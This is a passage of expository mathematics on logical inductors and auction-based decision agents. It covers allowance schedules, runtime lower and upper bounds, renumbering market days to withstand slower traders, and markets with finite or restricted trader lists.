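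The size of the allowance also causes a delay under the auction's rules. Suppose hypothesis 1 always recommends an option that pays 0.6, and promises exactly that. Hypothesis 10 recommends an option that pays 0.9, also as promised, and starts to receive its allowance in round 11. If no other hypothesis bids seriously, hypothesis 10 can't win until it has saved more than 0.6. Hypothesis i receives only 1/(n·i²) in round n, so this takes hypothesis 10 about 10^27 rounds. After its first win it has at least 0.9, and it wins every round from then on.

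An allowance of 1/(√n·i²) also satisfies both conditions and cuts the wait to about 1,100 rounds, but it weakens the guarantee against overestimation. After a million rounds, the bound is 0.0033 per round, about 140 times higher than before.

### An arbitrarily small slowdown

Suppose a program can list all the hypotheses, and each hypothesis runs in O(g(t)) steps in round t, where g grows at least as fast as log t. By Theorem 1 of Oesterheld and colleagues, some agent satisfies both conditions for all of these hypotheses and runs in O(g(t)·q(t)) steps. The function q must grow without limit and be computable in O(g(t)) steps, but it can otherwise grow as slowly as one likes.

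The proof uses the allowances to control when each hypothesis joins. The agent doesn't need to run a hypothesis before its first allowance, because the hypothesis has no money to bid until then. If m hypotheses have joined and the slowest takes C·g(t) steps, running them all takes at most m·C·g(t) steps. Both m and C must grow without bound, because the list of hypotheses is infinite and O(g(t)) permits any constant factor, but hypotheses join slowly enough that m·C never grows faster than q(t). Choosing the winner adds only about one comparison per hypothesis.

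A slower q makes the agent faster in each round but postpones the hypotheses. If each takes at most g(t) steps, about q(t) of them can run in round t:

| q(t) | Hypothesis 10 joins in round | Hypothesis 100 joins in round |
|---|---|---|
| t | 10 | 100 |
| √t | 100 | 10,000 |
| log t | 1,024 | 1.3·10^30 |
| log log t | 1.8·10^308 | a number with 4·10^29 digits |

A factor of log log t seems very small, since it never exceeds 10 in any computation that could finish. But this limit also means that no more than ten hypotheses would ever take part.

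After a hypothesis joins, its savings must still grow large enough for it to win. With the allowance 1/(n·i²), its savings depend on the ratio of the current round number to the number of the round in which it joined. Hypothesis 10 in the earlier example therefore first wins when this ratio reaches about 10^26, whatever the schedule. If it joins in round 1,024 instead of round 10, the round number of its first win is also about a hundred times larger.

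The factor q can't be removed altogether. By Theorem 2, no agent running in O(g(t)) steps can satisfy both conditions for the set of all O(g(t)) hypotheses, provided that it has at least two options and its estimate is below 1 in infinitely many rounds. Suppose such an agent existed. Then a hypothesis could run the agent's own program and recommend an option the agent does not choose, promising a reward of 1 when the agent's estimate is below 1 and 0 in all other rounds. This hypothesis runs in O(g(t)) steps, so it is in the set. It promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, but the agent never tests it in those rounds because it always picks a different option.

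This is the same kind of argument as the one that rules out polynomial-time logical inductors, but here the lower and upper bounds almost meet, because an agent can't match the hypotheses' time limit but any slowdown that grows without bound is enough. Polynomial time is not a class of the form O(g(t)), since no single polynomial exceeds all the others, but Oesterheld and colleagues say that their results extend to more general classes.

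The agent avoids LIA's slow search for prices because finding the highest bid doesn't require a fixed point. But it also produces much less, since it estimates only the reward of the option it chooses, whereas LIA prices many sentences at once and makes their prices consistent in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether one can strengthen their conditions to get similar consistency. They suspect that a logical inductor with some randomisation could be used to build one of their agents, but they do not claim the reverse.

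### Reading the market only on some days

Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time as the limit for traders, but the construction also works with other limits. *Oracle Induction Proofs*, for example, studies a related inductor in which an increasing function f(t), always greater than t, sets the traders' time limit. The same algorithm can also produce a market that withstands slower traders.

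Any logical inductor for polynomial-time traders becomes one for exponential-time traders if we keep only its prices on days 2^(2^n), which are days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. These become days 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on of a new market, and we read the deductive process on the same days. An exponential-time trader is one whose strategy for day n takes at most c·2^(n^c) steps for some fixed c.

To prove this, suppose that an exponential-time trader exploits the new market. We can then construct a second trader for the old market:

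1. On any day that is not of the form 2^(2^n), it does nothing.
2. On day N = 2^(2^n), it computes the first trader's strategy for day n and submits it, with every reference to an earlier day of the new market changed to the matching day of the old one.

The second trader buys and sells the same shares at the same prices, so it exploits the old market. Let N = 2^(2^n) be the number of the day in the old market. Since 2^n eventually outgrows n^c for any c, 2^(n^c) is less than N for all large enough n. The first trader therefore needs at most about c·N steps, which is polynomial in N, so the second trader is efficient. But no efficient trader can exploit the old market, so no exponential-time trader can exploit the new one.

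Here is the comparison for a trader whose strategy for day n takes 2^(n²) steps:

| Day n of the new market | Day of the old market | Steps the trader needs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 256 | 512 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 4.3·10^9 | 3.4·10^7 |
| 6 | 1.8·10^19 | 6.9·10^10 |
| 7 | 3.4·10^38 | 5.6·10^14 |

From day 5 on, the trader needs fewer steps than the number of the day in the old market.

Renumbering the days makes the market look much faster without speeding up any computation. If the old market is LIA with its traders listed by length, all traders of up to 10 bits have joined by day 4 of the new market, those of up to 20 bits by day 5, and those of up to 40 bits by day 6. But the new market's prices for day 6 take exactly as long to compute as LIA's prices for day 1.8·10^19. Two inductors that both need 300 days to learn a pattern may therefore use vastly different amounts of computation,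 so a delay in days is meaningful only together with the number of steps each day takes.

The converse does not hold. A market might have excellent prices on days 2^(2^n) and price every sentence at $0.50 on all other days. The prices on the selected days could form an inductor for exponential-time traders. But the full sequence of prices would never settle, and a simple trader could exploit it by buying "1 + 1 = 2" on the other days.

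### Markets for fewer traders

With a fixed list of N traders, all of them can join on day 1, and equal weights of 1/N give each the same profit cap. For a loss limit of $1, the formula derived for LIA gives a cap of 6·N dollars. If a trader lets its stakes grow, true sentences that the deductive process proves promptly can stay priced at $0.90 for at most about 178 days with a thousand traders and about 320 days with a million. Making the list a thousand times longer adds only about 142 days to this limit, but a thousand times as many traders must run each day.

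A finite list of traders also avoids the proof that prices take more than polynomial time to compute, because that proof relies on a trader that runs the market's own algorithm, and the list can leave this trader out. The price search may still be slow. Likewise, an agent that tests only a finite set of hypotheses can run in O(g(t)) steps. Theorem 2 doesn't apply, since the set need not include the hypothesis that contradicts the agent. But a finite set may be far too large to run. Oesterheld and colleagues mention all computer programs of 8 megabytes as a possible set, and the number of these programs has about 20 million digits.

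A single trader needs no time limit, because MarketMaker can withstand inefficient traders as well as efficient ones. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) gives a comparable result for ordinary price movements. For every computable trader, there is a computable sequence of prices that moves against each position the trader takes. The sequence depends on the trader, and the paper does not provide a single sequence that defeats them all. No computable market for mathematical sentences can withstand all computable traders, because one of those traders could compute the market's prices in advance.

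With a shorter list of traders, LIA may lose some of its properties, depending on which traders remain. Garrabrant and colleagues prove each property by describing a trader that would exploit any market without it. For example, if the price of a theorem stayed below $0.90, a trader could buy one share every day after its proof appears. If two sentences can't both be true, the price of "one or the other" must in the long run equal the sum of their prices. Otherwise, a trader could buy whichever side is too cheap and sell the other. On day n, a program can write down either strategy in about log n steps, so a market for linear-time traders keeps both properties. A market with finitely many traders guarantees these properties only for the sentences those traders cover.

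The proof that all prices settle uses a longer strategy. The trader must track how many shares it holds, which depends on every earlier price, and traders can use prices only through formulas. Its formula for day n therefore has about n lines, with day numbers of up to about log n digits. Writing this formula takes somewhat more than linear time, so the proof does not directly apply to a market for linear-time traders, although a shorter strategy may exist.

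The clearest loss is the ability to price the theorems in a pattern correctly before they are proved. Suppose writing down the n-th theorem in a sequence takes n³ steps. A polynomial-time trader can buy the n-th theorem on day n, so LIA learns to give it a high price that day. No linear-time trader can write the theorems down that quickly, so a market for such traders may keep mispricing the newest one, even though the price of each theorem eventually approaches $1.

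Renumbering the days can restore this property. If a market for linear-time traders is read only on days 2^n, no polynomial-time trader can exploit it, by the same proof as above, since 2^n eventually exceeds every polynomial in n. A market with restricted traders can therefore still learn every pattern that LIA learns, but it takes longer. For example, the renumbered market's prices on day 40 are the original market's prices on day 2^40, or about day 10^12.

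For a narrow task, a few well-chosen programs may be enough. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the agent chooses in round t between a known reward x and a bet that pays the 2^t-th binary digit of π. One hypothesis recommends the known reward and promises x, which the agent always receives if it follows the recommendation. Another recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the digits are as unpredictable as coin tosses and unrelated to when the agent tests the hypothesis, the bet pays 0.5 on average, which is enough to meet the second promise in the long run. To satisfy both conditions for these two hypotheses, the agent must eventually average at least the larger of x and 0.49. The two hypotheses don't help with any other kind of decision.

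Two agents of this kind can also play a game against each other repeatedly. If each agent's set includes all deterministic hypotheses that run in constant time, each agent earns on average at least as much as it could guarantee itself by always choosing one fixed action. Such simple hypotheses are enough because recommending the same action every time and promising its worst possible payoff takes almost no computation.

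In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues suggested trying a restricted market in practice, with a limited domain and a collection of constant-time and linear-time traders. Approximate methods such as gradient descent, which improves a guess by small steps, would find nearly stable prices. They considered it an empirical question whether such a market would learn useful logical patterns. Even if it did, the profit caps would not apply without a separate bound on TradingFirm's gains at the approximate prices. *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians from September 2026, still defines logical induction by its resistance to all polynomial-time traders.
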